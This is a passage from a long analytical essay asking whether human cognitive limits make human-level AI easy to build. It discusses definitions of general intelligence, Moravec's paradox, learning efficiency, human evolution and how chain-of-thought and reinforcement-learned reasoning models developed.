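where the sum runs over every possible landscape f. In other words, if every landscape counts equally, no method finds high ground faster than any other. Walking uphill works well on a smooth hill, but for every landscape where it helps there are others where it leads the searcher astray.

The same thing happens with prediction. One weather forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and another always predicts the opposite. If each day is either wet or dry, there are eight possible histories of three days, and each forecaster is right about the third day in four of them. But in a town where 80% of days are like the day before, the first forecaster is right 80% of the time and the second 20%, because some histories are much more common there than others.

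The theorem proves that no method is best for every problem and that every learner needs some inductive bias, but not that a successful learner must be narrow. In the real world, possible problems don't all occur equally often, and the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today is useful for predicting the weather, the price of bread and where the car keys are. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning about, but the regularities of the physical world are a very broad speciality.

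Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This would be a serious problem if it had to learn each task from scratch, but tasks overlap. A child who has learned fractions can use them in cooking, carpentry and music.

The theorem doesn't even settle the matter for universal intelligence, the very notion that Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing up with the general kind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as

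Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the system, μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is how well the system is expected to do there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, as they do in Squark's strict definition. The no-free-lunch theorem requires equal weights, so it doesn't apply to this average.

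According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter spoke of universal intelligence because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" to be the measure. People would presumably score well below the maximum on a universal measure. But Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong across so many environments. If they are right, every possible machine would also fall well short, so the human shortfall wouldn't show that human-level intelligence is easy to build.

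François Chollet takes a position between the two sides in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, accounting for what it knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the new tasks are from the old ones. If two students reach the same level of Spanish, one after 20 lessons and the other after 200, the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, provided she didn't already speak Italian. He holds that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, because his definition always refers to some range of tasks and the human range is finite.

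Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it doesn't have to be, because "general" often has limits in ordinary use. A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. Chollet's version also makes the disagreement easier to investigate, because researchers can test how quickly people learn tasks that are more or less similar to familiar ones.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

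Because they regard AGI as a confused goal, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system picks up new skills. A system could qualify without being able to do a task at first, as long as it could learn to do it.

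They reached this proposal by sorting existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks that count are all tasks, important ones, human ones, or important human ones. They argue that a good definition should describe something possible, mean what it appears to mean, and allow researchers to measure progress. By these standards, Legg and Hutter's definition fails because it describes something impossible, and definitions based on human abilities fail because they call a limited range "general". OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", fails because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing list of jobs.

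SAI has a similar problem. To measure how quickly a system learns, a tester still has to choose the tasks, and one system may learn to read X-rays faster while another learns to translate Korean faster. Outside the range of what people can do, only useful tasks count, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define "useful". The definition also still relies on a human standard, because a system has to beat people at everything people can do.

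That is a much higher standard than AGI at about the human level. LeCun accepts the premise of the argument from human limits, that people are limited, but he concludes that the field should aim higher. He also dismisses people who expect AGI within a year or two as delusional. So believing that people are limited doesn't commit anyone to expecting AGI soon.

The proposal also predicts that specialised AI systems will outperform general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that achieved dramatic gains by concentrating on predicting protein shapes, and they argue that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. Learning several tasks can make a model worse at each because they share its limited capacity, though learning tasks with a common structure can improve its performance. In a discussion that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published, LeCun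 likewise observed that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, but he mentioned a hope that more generic ones will follow.

The case against generality is weakened by the exception it makes for a general system that wins by directing each task to a specialised part of itself. A hospital treats almost any illness although each of its consultants treats only a few, and patients don't much care how the staff divide the work. If a machine could cover most human jobs in the same way, people would reasonably call it general.

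### If people are general, are the models?

Hassabis defends human generality in order to defend the idea of AGI. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego go further and conclude that, "by reasonable standards", AGI already exists (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In their 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they assume that individual people have general intelligence and argue that critics should not demand more of a machine.

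Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes how they reach their conclusion. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within those fields. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no person has the first two and nobody thinks people must be superhuman to count as intelligent. They don't require a body either, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Language models sometimes present false information as fact, but people have false memories and biases, and we don't conclude that people lack intelligence.

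Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes passing the Turing test. The middle level includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and most people have not reached the second.

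Chen and colleagues use human limits to rule out unfair tests, and then look at what the models can do. They don't infer from those limits that AGI will be easy to build, as the argument from human limits does. Their approach is sounder because the conclusion depends on the models' results. But the comparison is incomplete, because the levels mostly concern what a system can already do, whereas a new employee with no olympiad medals can spend six months learning how an unfamiliar office works. It is fair to ask whether a model can learn on the job too, since this requires neither perfection nor superhuman ability.

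LeCun makes a related objection in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He suggests that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge or skill. This test is demanding for people too. A plumber working on an unfamiliar boiler draws on years of training with other boilers, and it is hard to say how new a problem has to be before that training no longer counts.

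Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing test results with flexibility in the real world. Their paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is a longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that recent writers have weakened the term. For the original meaning they cite, among others, Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as impossible to satisfy.

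They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody credits pigeons with abstract reasoning. In a more recent comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident verdict.

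The news experiment is better evidence than the pigeons, because knowing when to withhold judgment is a useful ability, not just a different way to reach the same answer. Still, people aren't reliably good at it, as the overconfident readers of GPT-3's text showed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that models lack persistent goals and struggle with long chains of reasoning, but those judgments were about the models of the time and need rechecking with each new generation. Their economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, mainly concerns how firms use the technology, and even a capable system can have a small effect if few firms know what to do with it.

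Alfredo Vannacci's objection would apply however much the models improved. In *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers know how a language model works because they built it to predict tokens. In his view, this explains the model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour just as completely in terms of neurons, and people would still be intelligent. Knowing how a system produces its answers therefore doesn't show that the process isn't intelligent.

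Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects that Chen and colleagues judge intelligence only by what a system does. It suggests that intelligence may instead be an inner state, an impulse to raise doubts and resolve them. If that is what intelligence means, no test score could settle whether a machine is intelligent, and our evidence that other people are intelligent would also be indirect.

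The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to whether AI has it may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people associate with superintelligence or science-fiction robots.

### Ranking minds on a single line

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the grab-bag idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They oppose the common view that ranks minds on a single scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. They call the human level a shifting standard, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines mastered it, and a vague one, because nobody knows how to weigh a mind's strengths against its weaknesses.

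Suppose we score a person and a machine out of ten on three abilities. The person gets 3 for mental arithmetic, 4 for recalling facts and 9 for finding things in an unfamiliar kitchen. The machine gets 9, 9 and 2. If the abilities count equally, the machine wins 20 to 16. If the kitchen counts double, the person wins 25 to 22. Neither set of weights is obviously correct. With hundreds of abilities, there are even more ways to choose weights that produce a preferred winner.

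Chilson and Schwitzgebel also find it arguably unprincipled to use people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. People can pursue their goals only in a narrow set of places, not in the deep sea or interstellar space, and they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Some of these limits have more to do with people's bodies than their minds. With pencil and paper, people had calculated hundreds of digits of pi by the nineteenth century.

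If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, the claim that the human standard is "lower than it looks" has to be about a particular ability. The standard is low for working memory and mental arithmetic, and machines passed it long ago. It seems high for seeing and grasping objects in a cluttered room, which people find easy and engineers find very hard, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Psychologists' evidence about attention doesn't show that the standard for grasping a cup is low. A machine may also be far above people in one ability by the time it catches up in another, so there may never be a day when its abilities as a whole match a person's.

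But Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Comparisons like these aren't arbitrary, because nearly every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. The ranking becomes doubtful only when the two sides have very different strengths, as people and the best current models do. Even then, a researcher can list tasks, set a pass mark, and test whether a machine meets it.

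### Which disagreements are about facts

A disagreement is about words if both sides would predict the same result for every experiment. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about words in this sense. Both expect computers to beat Carlsen, both accept that finite systems have to specialise, and neither thinks a person could memorise a trillion arbitrary verdicts. They disagree about whether to call a mind with those limits general. The charge that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI is also partly about words.

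LeCun claims that people adapt well only to tasks like those they evolved for. Researchers could test this by having a computer randomly generate rules that can be described briefly, then comparing how fast people learn them with how fast they learn rules about food, animals or other people. Very slow learning of the random rules would support LeCun, at least if pencil, paper and some instruction didn't help. Chess can't settle the question, because the people who learn it grow up surrounded by games.

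Whether specialists beat generalists is also a factual question. A fair test would give one model that learns many tasks the same total computing power as a set of models that each learn one. The result will probably depend on whether the tasks share a structure. Whether a given model can learn an unfamiliar job or recognise when it lacks evidence is a factual question too, whatever we call a system that can.

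How we define general intelligence doesn't affect how hard it is to build a machine that does an accountant's work. A definition so strict that accountants fail it only makes human-level AI sound more modest.

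## Whether a modest human standard makes general intelligence easy to build

Step 5 of the argument holds that a lower standard is easier for a machine to meet. On a single scale this must be true, because every machine that meets the higher standard also meets the lower one. A locksmith who has to open any three of ten locks has at least as good a chance as one who has to open all ten, but he will still fail if he can't open even the easiest three. Similarly, a modest human standard makes human-level intelligence no harder to build than some better kind, but it may not be easy to build.

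### Four meanings of "easy"

Calling a machine easy to build can mean that a short program would be enough, that the program would need little computation, that engineers already have most of the ideas, or only that the machine needn't perform very well. A task can be easy in one of these senses and close to impossible in another.

A program that plays perfect chess is simple enough to fit on a few pages, and programmers have known how to write it since the 1950s. It follows every possible game to its end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. But running it is infeasible, because chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to visit each one once.

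Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other. The basic method takes a few lines of arithmetic and almost no computing power. The only hard part was thinking of it, and nobody published such a method until 1976.

A field can advance a long way with few new ideas and a great deal of computation, as language modeling has. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that in 2000 the AI a person could run at home was about as good as the best anywhere, because all of it was bad. By 2022, when Google announced the language model PaLM, the best system was far better than the chatbot in a home speaker. PaLM used much the same kind of network as GPT-2, with about 360 times as many parameters.

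Low performance is the sense that matters most to step 5, and it is a poor guide to difficulty. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. A pigeon can fly much farther, yet that flight came after generations of failed attempts by inventors. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is better at arithmetic than any person and costs very little to make.

### When a lower pass mark saves work

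A lower pass mark does save work if engineers already have a method that improves steadily with computation. Suppose a machine's score S depends on its computation C as

S = a log₁₀ C + b,

so that each tenfold increase in C adds a points. Lowering the pass mark by d points then divides the computation required by 10^(d/a). If a is 10, a machine that has to score 70 rather than 90 needs a hundredth of the computation.

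Lowering the pass mark helps only if the method keeps improving until it reaches the new mark. If the method levels off at 60, lowering the mark from 90 to 70 makes no difference, because both are out of reach. So the dispute over step 5 is largely about whether current methods level off below the human standard, which has little to do with how inattentive people are.

### porby's case for ease

The pseudonymous writer porby thinks intelligence has turned out to be much easier to achieve than people expected. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), porby argues that language models had already captured a surprising amount of it despite a severe handicap.

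A transformer, the kind of network behind the GPT models, is handicapped because it does a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each token it writes. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If someone asks it whether 7,919 is a prime number and allows only "yes" or "no", the question goes through 96 layers, just as "the cat sat on the" would. A person would complete the phrase at once but spend several minutes checking the number. The model can't do more calculations in sequence for the harder question, so a single step can give only an approximation.

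According to porby, if a machine with this restriction could write passable essays and working code, much of what people call intelligence must need less than they thought. Lifting the restriction should then yield a good deal more.

Having the model write out its working is one way to lift this limit. As porby puts it, the more incremental a sequence is, the less the model has to compute at each step. Multiplying 47 by 86 in one step is hard, but it is easier to work out 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two. A model with L layers that writes N tokens can apply up to N × L layers in sequence, so 500 tokens of working would give GPT-3 up to 48,000 layers instead of 96.

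This has a drawback. An older design, the recurrent network, passes an internal memory from each step to the next. As porby notes, a transformer can't do this in the same way. It can look back at its earlier calculations, but the results from its last layers reach the first layers of the next step only through the token it chose. GPT-3 picks each token from about 50,000, so that choice carries at most 16 bits. The model is a little like a person with a small working memory who has to write everything down.

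Porby left out the details of how to go further, citing concern, but insisted that nothing was stopping models from moving beyond constant-time steps. That claim has held up, since companies later trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, although Apple's puzzle tests showed that extra steps weren't enough by themselves.

Imitation was a less exciting explanation that also fit the 2022 evidence. The training text was full of the results of human thinking, and a model can imitate a result without having whatever produced it, as Hanson's students did in their exams. Progress since then on problems whose answers were not in the training text has weakened this explanation but has not ruled it out.

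If porby is right, intelligence is easy in the sense that it needs few new ideas. The claim that it needs little computation is much more doubtful, because progress since 2022 has required enormous data centres. This part of the case rests on what machines have done, so it would be just as strong if people never lost concentration.

### First on the planet

Porby does draw on human limits in another argument, that people are the first species on Earth with this kind of intelligence, not the best possible one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that we may be the stupidest species able to start a technological civilisation.

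The argument is that once a species is just clever enough to build on its own inventions, it goes from stone tools to computers much faster than evolution can redesign its brain. The species that builds the first computers is therefore likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed to do so. The human brain also had to meet two demands that are unrelated to thinking well and that engineers can ignore. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain already takes about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest.

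This is a good argument that the human level isn't a ceiling, but a much weaker one that the level is easy to reach, because it compares people with other possible minds and not with what engineers know how to do. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was also the first, and close to the worst that could fly at all. It was still hard to build, but its low standard helps explain why better aeroplanes followed so quickly. Similarly, "first, not best" may be better evidence about what would happen after AGI than about how soon someone will build it.

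Squark's appeal to luck is relevant too, since a species can be near the minimum even if evolution hardly ever gets that far.

### What drivers do while daydreaming

The main objection to step 5 is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought for only a very short time. The older skills feel effortless because most of the work happens outside awareness, so people underestimate how much work they involve.

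The paradox is a problem for the argument from human limits, which treats autopilot as an undemanding state that a machine could easily match. A driver who is planning his holiday still keeps to his lane, judges the gap to the lorry in front and slows down when a child stands too near the kerb. He gives the road very little attention, but engineers have spent decades trying to reproduce what he does. If LeCun is right that people are specialised for skills like these, the human standard is high on the tasks where machines have the most trouble.

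Driving also shows how demanding a standard inattentive people can set. In the early 2020s, American roads saw about 1.3 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, and many of those drivers were surely daydreaming. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as they are. The chance that a fleet of such cars covers n miles without a death is roughly

e^(−1.3 × 10⁻⁸ × n),

which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 230 million. A car can therefore drive perfectly for a year and give almost no evidence that it is as safe as a person.

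In a 2023 interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that his Tesla "looks like it does everything" but clearly still had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in a similar position. The same caution applies to porby's reasoning, because a system may learn most of a skill quickly and then take many years to learn the rest.

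Self-driving cars have taken longer to build than companies predicted. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks 2025) is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's seventh yearly review of forecasts he made in 2018 about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel. In an earlier review, he checked the dates by which car makers, their suppliers and taxi firms had promised self-driving vehicles. Many of these promises dated from around 2017. Companies had missed every deadline that had passed by January 2024, and some had withdrawn their forecasts. Brooks compares the mood of 2017 with the excitement in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI.

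Driverless cars did eventually reach the road. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has carried paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and by 2025 it was operating in several American cities. Based on its own studies, Waymo reports fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. The cars rely on expensive sensors, detailed maps and remote staff who help when the software can't handle a situation, so they don't yet match a person who can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and drive off. Still, they show that engineers could automate a large part of what drivers do without thinking.

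Household robots have further to go. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but the robots were slow and made frequent mistakes. Later that year, another company, 1X, began taking orders for a home robot and planned to have human operators control it remotely when it faced a chore it hadn't learned. Clearing a table, which most adults can do while thinking about something else, is still harder for AI than a mathematics exam.

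Moravec's paradox doesn't hold for everything people do effortlessly, however. Chatting takes most people no effort, and language models became good at it years before robots could handle kitchen work. The amount of available data may explain this better than how long ago the skill evolved. People have written trillions of words, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard fingers press on a wet glass. If so, a machine that could learn from as little practice as a person does would have much less trouble with kitchen work.

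### Learning from little

Some sceptics hold that general intelligence consists of the ability to learn quickly from very little new data. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that general intelligence requires this ability and that a large stock of slowly learned skills is not enough.

The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time video game about building bases and armies. The game was too complex for AlphaStar to learn from scratch, so it first imitated a large collection of human games. It then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster level. The essay compares this with an imaginary professional who has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. Even this extreme overestimate comes to only 23 years of practice, so the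 person learned more than 2,500 times as fast. With a more realistic 10,000 hours, the ratio would be over 50,000.

The ratio makes AlphaStar look worse than it should, because the professional could already see, plan and guess what an opponent wants when she took up the game. She had probably played similar games, too. A fairer comparison would start with a machine that has already learned a great deal. Large language models can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, though perhaps only when the examples resemble something in their training data.

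François Chollet's grid puzzles test for this, since each has its own rule. Language models did badly on the original set for years, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. Developers can train models on many similar puzzles, so the score doesn't prove that a model would learn something truly unfamiliar as fast. But it makes it hard to argue that these systems can't work out a new rule from a handful of examples.

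The puzzles don't test whether a system keeps what it learns. AlphaStar did not keep learning while it played people, and the essay reports a conjecture among top players that its win rate stopped rising because each region has only 200 Grandmasters, so the same people played it repeatedly and may have learned to beat it. According to the essay, the machine has the advantage in a best-of-five match but would lose it to the human over a hundred games in a month. The evidence is anecdotal, but most jobs are more like the month of games. For example, a new bookkeeper who learns in March that one client always misdates invoices still knows it in June.

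Could more computation and data make up for slow learning? The essay gives five reasons why not, and they are not equally good.

One obstacle is physical. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and adjusts itself according to how well it did. Companies have already scaled up this kind of training, and scaling it up by the same factor again would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. This is a serious obstacle to repeating the same method on a larger scale, but it doesn't rule out a more efficient method.

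The essay also claims that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text, and that no amount of computation will fill this gap in knowledge. That claim was already too strong when the essay appeared. In June 2025 Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video to predict what happens next. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could make a robot arm pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. Moving a cup is much easier than clearing a kitchen, but the model did learn something useful about the physical world from video.

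The point about missing data is stronger. Almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist because of patients' privacy, and even professors of clinical psychology have trouble finding sessions to show their students. Private business deals and the use of obscure factory tools are also rarely recorded. A trainee therapist can learn from some textbooks and a limited number of supervised sessions, but an AI system that needed thousands of times as much data would be unable to get it.

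How much slow learning matters depends on how easily a machine can practise. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and a machine needs 2,500 times as many. If a simulator can run 10,000 copies of the task at once, the machine finishes its 2.5 million hours in about ten days, so slow learning is only a minor problem. But to learn psychotherapy, the machine would need 2.5 million hours with real patients and wouldn't yet be competent for most of that time, which rules out the method.

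The fourth reason is that the world changes. A machine whose skills fit last year's tactics, tax rules or research questions will make mistakes when these change, and according to the essay, a system that can't adapt from a little data can't do research the way people do. Developers can retrain a model and give it notes to read, and every copy then benefits at once, which is an advantage people don't have. Employers can find out whether notes are a good enough substitute for learning on the job by giving the same system the same job for six months.

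The last reason is that language models supposedly can't generalise at all. The essay's evidence is that their trillions of words of output did not contain one correct and novel idea in any academic field. There was at least one, found by AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic checker scores them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. The system relied heavily on the checker, but the ideas came from the model, and later results in mathematics have made the essay's claim even harder to defend.

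So the sceptics are probably wrong about how little these systems can do with what they have learned, but probably right that people learn many things from far less practice. On Griffiths's account, people's short lives make them poor at chess compared with a machine that can play for thousands of years, but also made them quick to learn from little data. This matters for step 5 because, if generality is measured by learning speed, human limits made the standard harder to meet.

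### Whether evolution found something simple

Another argument that intelligence is easy to achieve comes from evolution. If a single small change turned an ape into a person, engineers who can already match an animal might be one idea away from AGI. Constantin took up this question in 2022 in a three-part series, *Is Human Intelligence Simple?* The Browser's *Nightmare Evolution* (2022) lists the first part, on evolution and archaeology, under 16 June.

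Constantin begins with how recently humans evolved. In a passage reprinted in Roughly Daily's *Homo sapiens, the only creature endowed with reason*, she dates the great apes, including humans, to the last 20 million years, or 0.5% of the history of life. *Homo sapiens* appeared only 800,000 to 300,000 years ago.

Early milestones such as tool use and cooking lie much further apart in time. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, while the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are about 1 million years old. Constantin reasons that a single brain change behind both should have produced them together, so she sees no sign of one. But she doesn't count such problem-solving as uniquely human, since some birds and other mammals use tools, and fish can learn to solve a puzzle for food. Uniquely human abilities did appear surprisingly recently, and she thinks it makes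 sense to start from the hypothesis that they share a physical cause.

The dates can't show whether she is right. Speech leaves no remains the way stone and ash do, so an ability may be much older than its first trace. An invention can also appear suddenly in one region because people who already had it moved in. And one small change could have had effects that built up over a long time. The Browser's summary of the post mentions scenarios in which a modest early gain set off feedback loops that put humans far ahead of other species.

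To see how such a loop might work, suppose 100 people know how to make a certain tool, and each teaches it to an average of R people in the next generation. If R is 0.9, only about 12 people know the method after 20 generations, and it soon dies out. If R is 1.1, about 670 know it, and they can start improving it. A slight gain in memory or patience could raise R from below 1 to above it. Archaeologists would then find no new inventions for a long time and then many, although people's brains had hardly changed.

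Genetic evidence is not conclusive either. In *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, the anthropologist John Hawks describes a study by Libedinsky and colleagues that dated genetic variants linked to traits in living people. The ages have two peaks, one within the last 150,000 years and a broader one around 1.1 million years ago. The two peaks seem to count against a single origin, but they don't rule one out, because such studies can only link a variant to a trait if people today differ in it. They would miss a mutation that made all humans intelligent, since everyone would have it by now.

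Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* reports a 2024 argument by the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi that small, gradual increases in the brain's capacity to process information are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence. They draw on research on animals, children, brains and machine learning. If they are right, the step from ape to human required more capacity but few new ideas, and porby sees language models the same way. Developers who had already built a system as intelligent as an ape might then need few new ideas to reach human-level intelligence.

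A trait can change rapidly without having a simple mechanism. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil, and in about a hundred generations they took one strain from roughly 5% oil to about 20%. Geneticists who later looked for the cause found some 50 regions of the genome, each with a small effect. *Homo sapiens* has had about 12,000 generations, enough for selection to adjust thousands of genes a little at a time. Human intelligence could therefore have evolved quickly by evolutionary standards and still be very hard to reverse-engineer.

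Even if the change that produced human intelligence was simple, it was a change to an ape's brain. Evolution had already spent more than 99% of its time developing the abilities that change built on, including seeing and grasping, which are still hard to build into robots. Knowing the change would therefore not be much help to someone who couldn't already build the rest.

### What follows for step 5

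Human limits support the claim that a machine needn't perform very well to match people, but only for some abilities. The human standard is low for working memory and for searching through many chess moves, but high for learning a job from a few weeks of practice and for driving with only one or two deaths per 100 million miles.

Human limits support the claim about computation only if engineers have a method that keeps improving up to the human level, the condition given earlier. The brain's achievements are better evidence that intelligence can run on few resources. The brain uses about 20 watts, so 30 years of learning takes around 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American household uses in six months. But this evidence depends on human ability, so human limits weaken it. If people were twice as capable on the same 20 watts, we'd have more reason to think that intelligence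 needs few resources.

Weaker performance also doesn't imply a simpler algorithm. The program that plays perfect chess is far shorter than one that reproduces an average club player's favourite openings and typical mistakes. Human flaws therefore make the description longer if the argument from human limits requires a machine to copy people. If the machine only has to perform as well as people do, those flaws allow more designs, but nothing guarantees that any of them is simple.

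Human limits are least informative about how many new ideas are still needed for general intelligence. An engineer who knows that people hold about four chunks of information in mind still doesn't know how to make a robot learn to work in a new kitchen in an afternoon. The useful evidence about missing ideas is where machines stop improving with more data and computation, and whether a small change to the method then makes them improve again.

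## Whether machines have gained deliberate reasoning since 2019

One such stall lasted from 2020 to early 2024. Developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold in those years, yet the best score on Chollet's original grid puzzles stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Later in 2024 a team called MindsAI reached 55.5% with a model that kept training on each puzzle it faced. In December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a slightly different set. Both systems used extra computation on each puzzle, which is roughly what a person does by concentrating.

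In 2019, Constantin thought that machines lacked effortful attention, and this gap was a problem for the argument from human limits. If machines can now do what people do when they concentrate, that removes one of the argument's main weaknesses.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often divide thought into two systems, a distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is quick and automatic. People use it to finish the phrase "salt and" or to hear that a friend on the phone is upset. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone works out whether 25 minutes between trains is enough time to buy lunch.

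Kahneman warned that System 1 and System 2 are convenient fictions, not parts of the brain. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further and argued that speed, effort, awareness and control don't reliably occur together. For example, a good typist decides what to write but probably couldn't say which finger types the "r". A machine could likewise have some features of System 2 and lack others, so a slow answer isn't necessarily a careful one.

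In December 2019, ten months after Constantin's essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew the same distinction in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He thought deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had become good at System 1 tasks such as recognising images. He wanted it to move on to System 2, meaning step-by-step reasoning and planning that would still work in situations unlike the training data. He hoped to achieve this with networks that handle a few high-level concepts at a time, rather than by returning to hand-written rules of logic. Developers instead made progress with a cruder method, keeping the transformer and having it write more words.

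### The other kind of attention

Transformers already had something called attention, but it shares little more than the name with the human kind. For the token it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers q, the query. For that token and each earlier one, it computes two more lists, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then gives each of these tokens the weight

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

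where d is the length of the query, and adds up the values in those proportions. The weights always sum to 1. After "the lamp on the desks", for example, the network can give "lamp" a large weight and so continue with "is" instead of "are".

The network computes attention in every layer for every token, whether the text is a proof or a shopping list. GPT-2 used this kind of attention when it gave the unicorns four horns. People, by contrast, can apply or withhold effortful attention, and its nearest equivalent in a language model is the amount of work the model does before it gives an answer.

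### Working on paper

In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, described a simple way to make a language model do more intermediate work before answering. The researchers put eight solved problems in the prompt, with the steps written out. The language model PaLM then solved 57% of a set of school word problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Much smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their scores did not improve. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79% on one set of arithmetic problems.

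Writing out the steps helps because, as porby explained, it lets a model do more calculations in sequence. In both experiments the researchers changed only the prompt, so the models could already solve many of the problems they had failed when they had to answer at once.

Prompting can draw out only the habits that a model has picked up from human text. OpenAI trained its next kind of model to reason by reinforcement learning, and released the first, o1, in September 2024 with few details of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own version in January 2025, when it released a similar model called R1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its score is then

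Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes every token in an attempt a little more likely if its score is positive and a little less likely if its score is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, those two each score about 1.73 and the other six each score about −0.58.

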